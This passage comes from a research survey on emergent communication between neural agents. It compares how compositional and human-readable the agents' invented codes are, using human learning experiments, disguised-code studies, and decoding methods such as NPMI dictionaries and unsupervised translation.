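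One of the six other measures tested receivers on new combinations, and it gave low scores to negation, context and mixed attributes. Korbak and colleagues suggest that their receiver may have been too limited to learn such rules. An English speaker would quickly understand "blue not-box", so this test underestimates how readable the negation code is. Tree reconstruction error probably overestimates how readable the mixed-attribute code is.

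Korbak and colleagues got these results by representing the parts as lists of numbers and combining them with simple arithmetic. When they combined the parts with a small neural network instead, even random and holistic codes had low errors, as Andreas's warning would suggest.

### AND, OR and NOT

In a game about single objects, agents never have to say "red" by itself, because every red object also has a shape. The set and concept games produce messages for "red" and for "triangle", so Mu and Goodman could study how these relate to the message for "red and triangle". For each of the 11 colours and shapes, they trained a small language model to imitate the sender's messages. They trained three more networks to imitate the effect of AND, OR and NOT.

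In the researchers' illustrative example, the sender's message is "aab" for red, "cbb" for triangle and "bca" for red triangles. The AND network receives "aab" and "cbb" and learns to produce "bca". It is trained the same way on many other pairs of concepts. The researchers then give it the messages for a pair it wasn't trained on, such as green and triangle, and pass its output to the receiver. If the receiver picks out green triangles, the network has learned an operation that works like "and" in the agents' language.

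This network can learn very complicated rules, which caused the problem when Korbak and colleagues used a neural network to combine parts. Mu and Goodman therefore tested it on new combinations, where memorised messages don't help. The table shows the receivers' accuracy on these combinations, with AND and OR taken together.

| Message given to the receiver | Set game | Concept game |
|---|---|---|
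| The sender's own | 86% | 84% |
| Built by the AND or OR network | 65% | 70% |
| The sender's message for the most similar concept | 56% | 56% |
| A random message | 50% | 50% |

The networks had found some regularity in the language. Their messages improved the receiver's performance over guessing by about 40 per cent as much as the sender's own messages did in the set game, and about 60 per cent as much in the concept game. The shortfall could be due to irregularities in the language or to the networks failing to find the right rule. Mu and Goodman couldn't test NOT in this way, because the 11 colours and forms gave the network too few examples to learn from.

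The agents' language was far from English. Their message for yellow triangles combined symbols from the messages for "yellow" and "triangle". Their message for green triangles used symbols from "green" but none from "triangle", so a person who had learned both words would probably take it to mean "green". Mu and Goodman also found that the sender sometimes sent an empty message, as it did for "not red" in one set game. They conclude that the agents' ways of combining messages are "not particularly interpretable". The games made the agents' vocabulary more consistent but didn't produce a grammar that people could use.

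### Rewarding a close guess

The choice between referential and reconstruction games also affects which things share a message. In *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) call a language semantically consistent if two referents with the same message are, on average, more alike than two chosen at random. They proved that the best languages in a reconstruction game scored by distance always have this property, provided that the sender can produce such a language and the receiver can learn any code. In a referential game with randomly chosen distractors, a language can be just as successful without it.

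Suppose four pictures differ only in brightness, with values of 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the sender has two messages. A sensible code uses one message for 1 and 2 and the other for 9 and 10, while a muddled code groups 1 with 9 and 2 with 10. In the reconstruction game, the receiver's best guess is the average brightness of the pictures that share the message. With the sensible code, it guesses 1.5 or 9.5 and is always off by 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. With the muddled code, it guesses 5 or 6 and is always off by 4, a squared error of 16.

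In a referential game with one randomly drawn distractor, the two codes are equally good. The receiver has to guess only if both candidates have the same message, which happens half the time with either code. In general, the agents' loss depends only on how many referents share each message, not on which ones.

The proof shows that referential games allow muddled codes, not that agents will develop them. Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on pictures of shapes and of handwritten digits, then compared how much pictures with the same message varied before and after randomly reassigning the messages.

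| Pictures and game | Reduction in variation | Topographic similarity | Correct choice from 41 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | 48% | 0.34 | 32% |
| Shapes, referential | 18% | 0.09 | 62% |
| Digits, reconstruction | 64% | 0.37 | 88% |
| Digits, referential | 31% | 0.36 | 79% |

Agents in the referential games grouped similar pictures to some extent, but much less than agents in the reconstruction games. The measure of similarity was the difference between the images as lists of numbers, which may not match what people notice, since two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. The reconstruction games' advantage also depends on rewarding close guesses, so it doesn't extend to every game in which the receiver reports what the sender saw.

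The researchers proved a stronger result about similar rather than identical messages. If the receiver is reasonably accurate and doesn't respond too differently to similar messages, the best sender in a reconstruction game will use similar messages for similar things. Their experiments didn't clearly confirm this prediction.

They studied a variant that resembles Mu and Goodman's concept game, though their analysis doesn't cover games with several targets. In this variant, the receiver never sees the sender's picture and has to find another one with the same label. The best languages for this game convey as much as possible about the label. This supports giving the two agents different pictures, although a holistic language could convey the labels just as well.

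### Teaching the concepts first

Agents that don't combine concepts in a regular way by themselves might do so after learning the concepts one at a time. Korbak, Kuciński and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Developmentally motivated emergence of compositional communication via template transfer*, using five colours and five shapes. A receiver first learned from two senders, one that had to convey only the colour and one that had to convey only the shape. Each sender used one symbol, in its own position in the message. The receiver then played the full game with a new sender.

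This raised topographic similarity from 0.30 to 0.85 and success with new combinations from 2 to 48 per cent. In one of the resulting languages, 8 meant magenta in the first position and box in the second, so a magenta box was "88". Someone who knew the ten meanings could correctly read the messages for 23 of the 25 objects. The training had separated colour from shape and given each its own position, so the new sender mainly had to adopt a system that the receiver had already learned.

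Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CTD*, extended this approach to larger worlds with a method they call "Composition through Decomposition". Their sender has a codebook, a list of numerical codes that serve as its words. To describe a picture, it converts the picture into numbers and picks the closest codes in the list. The agents learn the codebook during training, which has two steps:

1. **Decompose.** The sender sees 20 pictures that share one concept, such as blue, and sends one word. The receiver has to find another picture with that concept among 20 distractors.
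2. **Compose.** The pictures now share several concepts, such as blue and triangle, and the sender sends one word for each. The test uses combinations that were absent from training.

Carmeli and colleagues also tested agents after the first step, before any training on combinations. The table gives the accuracy on new combinations, where guessing would succeed about 5 per cent of the time. The last column shows how well the words matched human concepts after both steps, where a score of 1 means one word for each concept.

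| World | Second step only | First step only | Both steps | Match with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects listed by five attributes | 25% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Pictures of shapes | 26% | 81% | 99% | 1.00 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41% | 89% | 81% | 0.95 |
| QR codes | 98% | 48% | 95% | 0.17 |

For shapes, a reader would need to learn only 17 words (five shapes, six colours and six positions) to understand messages about all 270 combinations. Word order doesn't matter, so there is no grammar to learn. By these measures, the language is much more readable than any that Mu and Goodman obtained, though Carmeli and colleagues also judged it with formulas rather than human readers.

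The method did less well with everyday photographs. Accuracy was 65 per cent with both steps, hardly better than the 63 per cent without the first step, and the match with concepts was 0.64. When the sender saw only one photograph in the second step instead of 20, accuracy rose to 92 per cent but the match fell to 0.36. The agents seem to have described incidental details, as in Mu and Goodman's reference game. For objects listed by attributes, using a single target in the first step reduced the structure to almost random levels.

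The QR codes encoded the same five attributes as the listed objects, but changing one attribute changed the whole pattern. The agents identified the codes very accurately with messages that nobody could break into parts. For a red, massive, classic, ceramic circle, the sender used the words 37, 1, 32, 43 and 38. When the material changed to leather, it used 13, 27, 25, 34 and 36. This language still got a perfect score on adjusted mutual information, one of the measures Mu and Goodman used to support their claim of interpretability.

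Much of the structure in the successful languages came from the training. The researchers chose the concepts in advance, using labelled data to assemble sets of pictures that shared exactly one concept. They also gave the agents as many words as there were concepts, and set the length of each message to the number of concepts it had to express. When they allowed 20 words for the ten digits, one version of the codebook used several words for some digits, and the match fell from 1.00 to 0.67. Results were also worse when messages had more or fewer words than concepts to express.

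The way of combining words was also built in, because the sender lists the codes closest to the picture. The agents still had to learn to recognise each concept and agree on a word for it. Teaching the concepts first was not enough without the codebook. When Carmeli and colleagues used the same two steps with a standard Gumbel-softmax sender, accuracy for the listed objects fell from 99 to 74 per cent, and the language became hardly more compositional. They leave open whether a sender could find suitable concepts for the first step without human labels.

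## Regularities people can learn and regularities only networks can

Psychologists' experiments on people support the idea that compositional structure makes a language easier to learn. However, those experiments used languages that other people had created. A code can also be regular in a way that neural networks learn easily but people hardly notice.

### Ten languages that people invented

In *What makes a language easy to learn?*, Raviv, de Heer Kloots and Meyer (2021) taught ten small languages to 100 Dutch-speaking adults, ten to each language. The languages came from an earlier game, described by the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics in *Community size matters when people create a new language*. Groups of four or eight people described scenes to one another using only nonsense words. In each scene, one of four shapes moved in a straight line from the centre of the screen.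 The direction varied, and every scene had its own blue pattern.

Raviv and colleagues measured structure with topographic similarity, counting a difference in shape as 1 and a difference in direction as a fraction of 180 degrees. They picked ten of 144 languages, two at each of five levels of structure, with scores from 0.07 to 0.84. They chose languages with fairly short labels that were not too easy to confuse, so that these features would not distort the comparison.

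Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024), in *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?*, printed some of the labels. These come from one of the most structured languages:

| Shape | Direction | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | nif-a |
| 3 | 180° | pti-a |
| 1 | 90° | wef-t |
| 2 | 225° | nif-as |
| 4 | 210° | smut-aas |
| 1 | 240° | wef-ssa |

The part before the hyphen names the shape. After the hyphen, "t" means 90 degrees and "a" means 180. The label for 225 degrees suggests that "s" means 270, since 225 is halfway between 180 and 270. The longer endings work like averages, so "aas" gives (180 + 180 + 270) ÷ 3 = 210, and "ssa" gives (270 + 270 + 180) ÷ 3 = 240. A learner who notices even part of this system can label new scenes. In the least structured language, by contrast, shape 4 was "gtgt" at 225 degrees, "ftft" at 120 and "kite" at 60.

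Each learner studied 23 labelled scenes, first in two halves and then all together. They watched each scene with its label for ten seconds, practised picking the right scene for a label, and practised typing the label for a scene, with corrections. By the end they had encountered each label nine times. They then typed the labels from memory and made up labels for 13 new scenes, which combined the familiar shapes with directions in new ways.

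### How much structure people needed

People remembered the most structured languages best, improved fastest while learning them, and were better at picking the right scene for a label. But when Raviv and colleagues counted only perfectly typed labels, people did worse with partly regular languages than with completely irregular ones. Accuracy was lowest for languages with a structure score of about 0.36.

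Counting only perfect answers treats one wrong letter as a complete failure, so the researchers also gave credit for near misses, a measure they chose after seeing some of the data. This removed most of the dip, but people still did about equally well with languages of low and medium structure. The medium-structure languages sometimes used one label for several scenes, but even having fewer labels to memorise gave people no clear advantage.

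Raviv and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who learn an irregular language soon stop looking for rules and memorise the labels, while people who learn a partly regular one find some rules and keep looking for others that don't exist. The dip may not occur with every set of languages. *Systematic languages are easier to learn*, a preprint based on data collected in 2011, tested 80 English-speaking adults on languages ranging from fully random to fully systematic. Their average error fell as the languages became more systematic.

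If partial structure doesn't help people, many of the languages that agents invent may be hard to learn. The languages invented by Conklin and Smith's agents and by Rita and colleagues' agents all scored below 0.5 for topographic similarity, although Ren and colleagues' iterated learning produced one comfortably within the range where people did well. Scores from such different experiments aren't strictly comparable, but a moderate score gives little reason to expect people to find a language easy.

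The new scenes had no correct labels, so Raviv and colleagues checked whether people gave similar labels to similar scenes, following the patterns in the labels they had typed from memory. People did this more as structure increased, with no dip at intermediate levels. Everyone who had learned a highly structured language reported knowing how to label the new scenes, and some hadn't noticed that the scenes were new. The researchers had to invent the measure for this test and advise caution about it.

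People who had learned the same structured language also gave the new scenes similar labels, although they had never spoken to each other. If ten people independently choose nearly the same label for a scene, another learner would probably understand it, so this is the study's best evidence that people could understand new messages. The evidence is indirect because the test asked people to write new labels rather than interpret them.

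### The same languages in networks

Galke and colleagues trained 100 small recurrent networks on each of the ten languages. The networks started with no knowledge of any language and went through 100 rounds of training modelled on the human lessons. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5, a large language model already trained on human languages. They gave it the 23 scenes and their labels as text, followed by one scene for it to label.

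The small networks learned structured languages faster, but they eventually memorised all ten. Their labels were scored from 0 to 1 on how closely they matched the correct ones. After 40 rounds, this score was 0.094 higher when a language's structure score was about 0.28 higher. After 100 rounds, the networks averaged 0.965, and the same difference in structure went with a difference of only 0.005. People got 33 per cent of the familiar labels at least slightly wrong, compared with 14 per cent for the small networks and 7 per cent for GPT-3.5, which only had to copy them from its prompt.

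With new scenes, the advantage of structure grew during training instead of disappearing. The networks followed the patterns of structured languages more consistently, agreed more with one another, and gave answers closer to people's. These are some of the labels for new scenes:

| Structure of the language | Shape and direction | Person | Small network | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2, 360° | kokoke | seefe | tik-tik |
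| Low to medium | 4, 225° | gntsoe | gntuu | gntsii |
| Medium to high | 1, 225° | fas-huif | fas-huif | fas-huif |
| High | 1, 315° | wef-ks | wef-kks | wef-kks |
| High | 4, 60° | smut-tkk | smut-tk | smut-ttk |

The low-structure language had no rule to apply, so the three answers have nothing in common. In the high-structure language, all three learners named the shape correctly and differed only on the direction. If "k" means 0 or 360 degrees, the averaging rule gives "ttk" for 60 degrees, which was GPT-3.5's answer, and the person's answer, "tkk", would mean 30 degrees.

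This is strong evidence that structure helps both people and networks, but only weak evidence about how well people would read languages invented by machines. People invented all ten languages, and the researchers chose which ones to use. The inventors could type vowels, consonants and a hyphen, and in the structured languages above the hyphen marks where the word for the shape ends. Agents' messages usually lack such a marker. The small networks also had some help, because they received shape and direction as separate inputs instead of having to find them in a video.

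Galke and colleagues conclude that whatever is clearer to people is also clearer to neural networks, but this doesn't imply the reverse. Testing whether networks can learn regularities that people can't requires codes that people would be unlikely to invent.

### Disguising a compositional code

In *Neural Networks Can Understand Compositional Functions That Humans Do Not*, Perkins (2021) created such codes from a plain compositional one, in which each value has its own word and a message is one word after another. Perkins disguised this code by applying a fixed rule to every message.

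Three of these rules are easy to try on a small example. Here "ab" means red, "da" means blue, "bd" means circle and "ca" means square:

| Object | Plain | Letters rearranged | Running total | Words reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | abbd | dabb | abcb | bdab |
| Red square | abca | aacb | abdd | abca |
| Blue circle | dabd | ddba | ddad | bdda |
| Blue square | daca | adca | ddbb | daca |

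We rearrange each plain message by writing its fourth letter first, then its first, third and second. The letters for red still appear in the same places every time, "a" second and "b" fourth, but a letter from the shape word now separates them.

For the running total, we treat the letters as numbers (a = 0, b = 1, c = 2, d = 3) and use this rule:

new letter = (previous new letter + old letter) mod 4

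"Mod 4" means that the count returns to 0 after 3. The plain message for a red circle is "abbd", or 0, 1, 1, 3. The running totals are 0, 1, 2 and 5, and 5 becomes 1, so the new message is "abcb". The colours are still easy to recognise, because every red object starts with "ab" and every blue one with "dd". But "circle" is now "cb" after red and "ad" after blue. To recover the plain message, a reader has to subtract each letter from the one after it.

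In the last column, the words stay whole but their order depends on the shape. The shape word comes first for circles, and the colour word comes first for squares. Perkins compares this to French, where "neuve" follows its noun and "nouvelle" comes before it.

A fourth rule mixes the whole message by turning its letters into a long list of zeros and ones, multiplying the list by a fixed grid of random numbers, and converting the result back into letters. Each new letter can therefore depend on every old one. In one of Perkins's examples, changing a single attribute turned the plain message "dadacbbba" into "dadacbcca", so only the seventh and eighth letters changed. The mixed version went from "debebbaad" to "bdbcabaad", a change in the first, second, fourth and fifth letters. Perkins knows of nothing in human language that works like this or like the running total.

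### Which networks learned which codes

Perkins tested networks on much larger codes, with five attributes of ten values each (100,000 objects) and messages of 20 letters from an alphabet of four. The table shows how long senders had to train to get 80 per cent of the letters right, as a multiple of the time they needed for the plain code. Perkins stopped training when this multiple reached 20. The transformer is the type of network behind large language models.

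| Sender | Letters rearranged | Mixed | Running total | Words reordered | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, two layers | 1.0 | 2.1 | Over 20 | 7 | Over 20 |
| LSTM, one layer | 1.0 | 2.2 | 7 | 1.6 | Over 20 |
| LSTM, two layers | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 1.4 | Over 20 |
| Transformer, one layer | 1.0 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.1 | Over 20 |
| Transformer, two layers | 1.1 | 2.2 | 10.4 | 2.0 | Over 20 |

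Rearranging the letters made almost no difference to any of these networks, and mixing the message only about doubled the time they needed to learn. They were far slower with a holistic code of the same size, so they must have been using the regularity of the disguised codes rather than memorising every message. But the feed-forward network failed to learn the running total in the time allowed, and the others took 5 to 10 times as long as with the plain code, though an LSTM with about 13 million parameters took only 2.7 times as long.

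Receivers are a closer comparison for human readers, since they interpret messages. Perkins trained them on each code for as long as they took to reach 95 per cent accuracy on the plain code. A one-layer LSTM then got 93 per cent of the attribute values right with rearranged letters, 88 with reordered words, 83 with the running total and 53 with the mixed code. It got 9 per cent with a holistic code, which is about chance. The running total was much easier for this network to read than the mixed code, although it had been harder for LSTM senders to write. Decoding it takes only two neighbouring letters at a time, which suits a network that reads letter by letter. A feed-forward receiver did worse on the running total, with 44 per cent, than on the mixed code, with 77.

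All these figures come from training data and show how quickly the networks learned each code. Perkins did not test the networks on combinations they had never seen.

### What people did with the disguised codes

Perkins tested people with an online game called Secret Spy Codes, in which they had to type the code for a coloured shape. One version used random two-letter words for three colours and three shapes. The other used English abbreviations, such as "grn" for green and "tri" for triangle, for five colours and five shapes. Players could look up the codes for all the objects except three, whose colours and shapes they had seen only in other combinations. Between 15 and 21 people played with each code. These are their average scores on the three missing objects:

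| Code | Random words | English abbreviations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20% | 60% |
| Letters rearranged | 4% | 20% |
| Mixed | 2% | 4% |
| Running total | 4% | 2% |
| Words reordered | 6% | 70% |

With English abbreviations, people did well when the words stayed whole, even if their order changed, and badly when the words were broken up. The groups were small, and the figures of 20, 60 and 70 per cent each have a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference between 60 and 70 could be due to chance.

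The abbreviations also make the result hard to interpret. Someone who sees "redcir" already knows both words, so they don't have to discover that it has two parts. Rearranging the letters obscures the English words, and the running total hides them almost completely. People may have failed because they no longer recognised the words, not because such rules are inherently hard to learn.

The random words avoid this problem, but people then had trouble with every code. They got only 20 per cent right even with the plain code, and only 6 per cent when the words were reordered. So Perkins's conclusion that people readily understand reordered words holds only for words they already know. Raviv and colleagues' learners did much better with unfamiliar languages, perhaps because they had pronounceable labels, hyphens and a structured course of lessons. Perkins's players could look up most answers,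 so they had less reason to learn the code. They also averaged only about 15 to 30 minutes on the game.

The comparison between people and networks is also uneven. People had to handle new combinations after seeing at most 22 examples, while networks trained on codes for 100,000 objects and Perkins measured how fast they learned. Most people in the experiment did not spot these rules in a short game, but they might still learn them under other conditions, for instance with a pencil and an explanation of the running total.

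The evidence that networks find reordered words difficult is also weaker than Perkins suggests. Only the feed-forward network learned them much more slowly, and the LSTMs learned them faster than the mixed code.

Perkins proposes that agents may invent codes of this disguised kind, which would explain why Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues found languages that worked for new combinations without looking compositional. This is a hypothesis, because Perkins wrote all the codes and did not look for the same rules in languages that agents had invented. In a further experiment, Perkins taught a sender and a receiver the same code, then let them change it as they continued training together. They changed the mixed code least, even less than the plain one, for reasons Perkins could not explain. So a code that people can't follow may be quite stable once agents have learned it, whether or not they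 would invent it themselves.

### Parts that people can use

A code can be systematic, meaning that a fixed rule produces every message, without having parts that people can use. The two sets of experiments suggest that one requirement for usable parts is that the letters of a word stay together. In the rearranged code, every value keeps the same letters in the same positions, yet people's accuracy with English abbreviations was 20 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the plain code. Networks learned both codes equally fast.

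Standard measures of compositionality do not capture this difference. Perkins found that the plain and rearranged codes scored high on them and the rest scored low. Topographic similarity, for example, stays the same if every message has its letters rearranged in the same way. The rearranged code, which people mostly failed to use, therefore scored higher than the reordered one, with which people got 70 per cent right when the words were familiar.

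Parts also need to be stable, although people can cope with some dependence on context. In one of the languages that Raviv and colleagues taught, "pok" at the start of a label meant the second shape, and at the end it meant a direction of roughly 300 degrees. Readers can tell which meaning applies from where "pok" appears. In the running-total code, by contrast, the word for a circle changes with the colour before it, and in a longer message it would change with everything before it.

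The parts must also stand for attributes that people notice, but these experiments support this only indirectly. The people who invented the structured languages chose to describe shape and direction, and other people then found those languages easy. Nobody taught learners a language with equally clear words for unfamiliar attributes, such as whether an object is "matched" or "mixed" in the world of four referents. People might learn such a language reasonably well once they saw what the words referred to. The mixed code would give them much less to learn from, because no stretch of letters in it reliably stands for anything. Yet most of the networks learned to write it in about twice the time they needed for the plain code.

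## Decoding agents' messages, and a test with human readers

Perkins's players had to find the parts of a code themselves from a few examples. An analyst can instead run a program over thousands of recorded messages and give readers the result as a dictionary or a translation. How well this works depends on the code and on what the analyst already knows about the agents' world.

### Building a dictionary by counting

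Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024), in *Speaking Your Language*, built a dictionary for agents that communicated about position. In their game, the receiver saw a row of 60 numbers in random order. The sender saw only five neighbouring places in the row, with a blank where the target number should be, and didn't know which part of the row they came from. The sender had to identify the target by its neighbours, for instance as the number two places to the right of 18. Each message had three symbols from an alphabet of 26. The receiver chose among five numbers, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time, but trained agents succeeded more than 90 per cent.

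To find out which symbols went with which meanings, the researchers used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), a measure that linguists use to find words that tend to occur together:

NPMI = log₂[p(symbol, meaning) ÷ (p(symbol) × p(meaning))] ÷ −log₂ p(symbol, meaning)

Here p(symbol) is the share of messages that contain a symbol or group of symbols, p(meaning) is the share of rounds in which a possible meaning applies, and p(symbol, meaning) is the share of rounds with both. NPMI is 1 if the two always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never occur together.

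Suppose the number 18 is visible in one round out of 16. In a quarter of those rounds, the sender refers to it with the pair of symbols 0, 2, which it never uses for anything else. Then p(symbol) and p(symbol, meaning) are both 1/64, and p(meaning) is 1/16. NPMI is log₂ 16 ÷ log₂ 64 = 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67. The pair always means 18, but it scores less than 1 because the sender often refers to another visible number instead. An analyst therefore has to accept scores below 1. Lipinski and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and kept the ones that gave the most accurate dictionaries, usually 0.5.

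Their program looks for three kinds of entry:

1. **Whole messages.** It compares each complete message with each kind of situation, such as "the target is first in the row" or "15 is just to the left of the target".
2. **Words for numbers.** It compares single symbols and pairs of neighbouring symbols with the numbers in view.
3. **Words for positions.** In messages that contain a word for a number, it takes the symbols that are left over and checks whether they go with that number's position relative to the target.

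These are some of the entries they found:

| Message | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 11, 11, 11 | The target is first in the row |
| 0, 11, 11 | The target is second in the row |
| 12, 16, 14 | 15 is just to the left of the target |
| 7, then any word for a number | The target is two places to the right of that number |
| Any symbol, then 0, 2 | The number is 18 |
| Any symbol, then 8, 14 | The number is 30 |

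The message "7, 0, 2" therefore means that the target is two places to the right of 18. Someone with this dictionary could also interpret "7, 8, 14" without having seen it before. But the program found separate words for positions in only about a quarter of the 16 pairs of agents.

### Trying the dictionary out on the receiver

Lipinski and colleagues tested the dictionaries by writing messages with them. They picked entries at random, made up rows of numbers to match, and sent the messages to the receiver.

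| Entries used | Average accuracy | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole messages for the ends of the row | 90% | 94% |
| Whole messages for a number and its position | 36% | 37% |
| Words for numbers only | 22% | 28% |
| Words for numbers and positions | 30% | 78% |

This is a good test because a dictionary can look sensible to an analyst and still be wrong. Adding the words for positions raised accuracy, which suggests that at least some of those entries were right. Lipinski and colleagues describe the language as interpretable by humans and cite 78 per cent, but that figure comes from the best pair of agents. The average was only ten points better than guessing. The entries that worked 90 per cent of the time cover just 1 to 2 per cent of the data.

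So the dictionaries left out most of what the receivers could understand. Lipinski and colleagues suggest that the choice of some words may depend on context, much as English speakers use "pilot" for a plane but not for a car. Other messages may combine their parts in more complicated ways, as Perkins's disguised codes do, which the program can't detect.

The method needs a record of what the sender saw in each round and a list of possible meanings to count. In Language 2, where the first symbol shows whether colour and shape "match", A goes with red objects half the time and blue ones half the time, so the NPMI of A and red is log₂[¼ ÷ (½ × ½)] ÷ log₂ 4 = 0. An analyst who counted only colours and shapes would find the words for circle and square but no meaning for A or B. If the analyst added "matched" to the list, A would score 1, the maximum.

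Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont describe a similar program in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*. It groups messages by the value of an attribute and looks for positions where the symbol is the same throughout a group but not across all messages. They tested it on agents that described pictures of two shapes, each filled or empty. One sender's messages varied in only three of their ten positions, and the sender put the symbol 10 in all three when both shapes were filled but different. The program could find this meaning because the researchers had added "both filled" to the basic list of shapes and arrangements. The program also found that none of this sender's messages revealed how the shapes were arranged.

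With photographs of people, animals and round objects, their agents succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, but topographic similarity was about zero. The program still found patterns, though for one sender each pattern took up nearly the whole message and stood for a single value, such as "skateboarding". The researchers say their method may not work well on holistic languages like this.

Neither study gives clear evidence that compositional languages are easier to decode. Lipinski and colleagues' whole-message entries were slightly more accurate on average than their combined ones, although the best combined dictionary was far better than any whole-message dictionary for ordinary positions. The decoding programs also search for pieces with a fixed meaning, so they are bound to do better with languages that have such pieces. They cannot distinguish a code with a more complicated rule from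 one with no rule.

### One word for each concept

The method in *Concept-Best-Matching* is stricter, since it pairs each word with at most one human concept and each concept with at most one word. The analyst counts how often each word appears in messages about each concept, and a standard algorithm then finds the set of pairs with the highest total. These are the counts for Language 2 when each of the four objects appears once:

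| Word | Red | Blue | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The best total comes from pairing C with circle, D with square, A with red and B with blue, which gives 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6. (Swapping red and blue gives the same total.) We then divide by the number of words in all the messages, which is 8, so Language 2 scores 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. Language 1 scores 8 ÷ 8 = 1. If a message and its correct description differ in length, we count the words in the longer one.

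A reader who used this dictionary would get the colour right only half the time, the same as by guessing, despite its fairly high score of 0.75. With only two colours, a meaningless word will often be right by luck. Luck raises scores much less in larger worlds, so scores from worlds of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

The researchers applied the method to a game like Mu and Goodman's, in which the sender describes what a set of objects has in common. They used two worlds, one with pictures of shapes and 17 concepts, the other with objects listed by five attributes and 50 concepts. They tried a standard Gumbel-softmax sender and a "quantised" one, whose words are short strings of zeros and ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

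| World | Concepts to express | Sender | Accuracy | Match with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 1 | Standard | 84% | 0.62 |
| Shapes | 1 | Quantised | 87% | 0.52 |
| Shapes | 4 | Standard | 78% | 0.52 |
| Shapes | 4 | Quantised | 83% | 0.55 |
| Listed objects | 1 | Standard | 86% | 0.38 |
| Listed objects | 1 | Quantised | 92% | 0.73 |
| Listed objects | 4 | Standard | 63% | 0.24 |
| Listed objects | 4 | Quantised | 77% | 0.23 |

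The best score, 0.73, came from agents that sent one word for one concept and so had nothing to combine. When the agents had to express four concepts about the listed objects, fewer than a quarter of their words matched.

The analyst gets a list of what went wrong as well as a score. In the first row of the table, the sender had only 11 words for 17 concepts, so it used some of them for several concepts, and the algorithm could match only 10. Quantised senders had more words than they needed and sometimes used several for the same concept. In a separate test, the researchers gave a quantised sender a huge vocabulary and let it use four words for one concept. The receiver understood the messages, with accuracy rising to 99 per cent, but the sender used 3,899 different words in 1,000 messages about 17 concepts. The match fell to 0.001, so a dictionary of this language would be useless.

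Carmeli and the same two colleagues later used this score to judge their "Composition through Decomposition" method. They found that teaching the concepts first raised the match score from 0.25 to 1.00 for the listed objects and from 0.47 to 1.00 for shapes. The language for the listed objects scored only 0.05 for positional disentanglement, because its words had no fixed order.

Matching requires even more prior knowledge than Lipinski and colleagues' method, because the analyst needs the correct description of every target in terms of a fixed list of concepts. Carmeli and colleagues got their perfect scores with agents trained on the same list, so the scores don't show that the method could decode a language whose concepts nobody knew.

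These researchers define a compositional language as one with a high score, so compositionality doesn't simply make matching easier. This narrow definition counts synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" as a fault, and it would miss a word made of two symbols, such as "0, 2" for 18. Another program, CSAR, described in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025), can find longer words, such as "3, 6", which it paired with "not gray". Its designers tested it on human languages and on artificial ones, because nobody has a correct list of words for a language that agents invented.

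### Translating without paired examples

Levy, Paradise and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025), adapted a method for translating between human languages without any translated texts to learn from. It needs only a large collection of the agents' messages and a large collection of English sentences, with no list of concepts and no record of which messages match which sentences.

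Their agents played a referential game with photographs of everyday scenes from a collection of about 117,000, each with five English captions. The agents never saw the captions. Messages had six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and the receiver chose among ten photographs. The translator learned in three steps:

1. It learned English from a large body of text.
2. It learned to process the agents' messages with the same network.
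3. It translated messages into English and back again, and English captions into messages and back, and learned from its failures to recover the originals. It also practised repairing damaged sentences.

A translator can recover the original message even if its translation is wrong. If a translator of Language 1 always took A to mean blue and B to mean red, it would still recover every message perfectly. To avoid such mistakes, it has to rely on patterns in the two collections. If red objects are more common than blue ones, the more common symbol probably means red. If everything is equally common, as in our world of four objects, the translator can't tell which symbol means which color.

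Levy and colleagues compared four games that used different methods to choose the distractors. They scored translations with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human caption, and with CLIP, a network that measures how well a text fits a picture.

| Distractors | Example when the target is a giraffe | Agents' accuracy | BLEU | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
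| Same category | Another giraffe | 71% | 7.4 | 0.180 |
| Same broad group | A cow | 77% | 6.1 | 0.176 |
| Random | A fire hydrant | 80% | 6.9 | 0.183 |
| Each from a different category | A zebra and a surfer | 78% | 9.2 | 0.191 |

Translations of untrained agents' messages scored only 0.07 on BLEU and 0.151 on CLIP, so the translator was clearly extracting some information from the trained agents' messages. But real captions scored 0.29 on CLIP, and even the best translations closed less than a third of the gap in CLIP score between meaningless messages and human descriptions.

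The researchers also used the method to translate Chinese captions into English, but they had only about 30,000 Chinese captions, and BLEU was only 5.7. The translations were poor. One caption about two zebras walking in grassland became "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the agents' languages are as easy to translate as Chinese.

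### Fluent translations of short messages

The translations of agents' messages are also fluent and often partly wrong. The longer version of *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* gives examples selected from the thousand best translations. One describes a photograph of a dog on a bed with a stuffed animal as "A child sitting on a bed with a stuffed animal." Another describes a red and white bus as blue and white. For a photograph of a man on a skateboard, the sender just repeated one symbol, and the translator produced "A man riding a skateboard down a street."

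One repeated symbol can't represent a man, a skateboard and a street separately. It may be a label for a whole type of scene, and the translator has learned from the captions what such scenes usually contain. Levy and colleagues noticed that the translator tends to add details, such as a computer mouse that wasn't in the picture, and suspect that it pads its output to the usual length of a caption. Someone who reads only the English can't tell which words came from the message.

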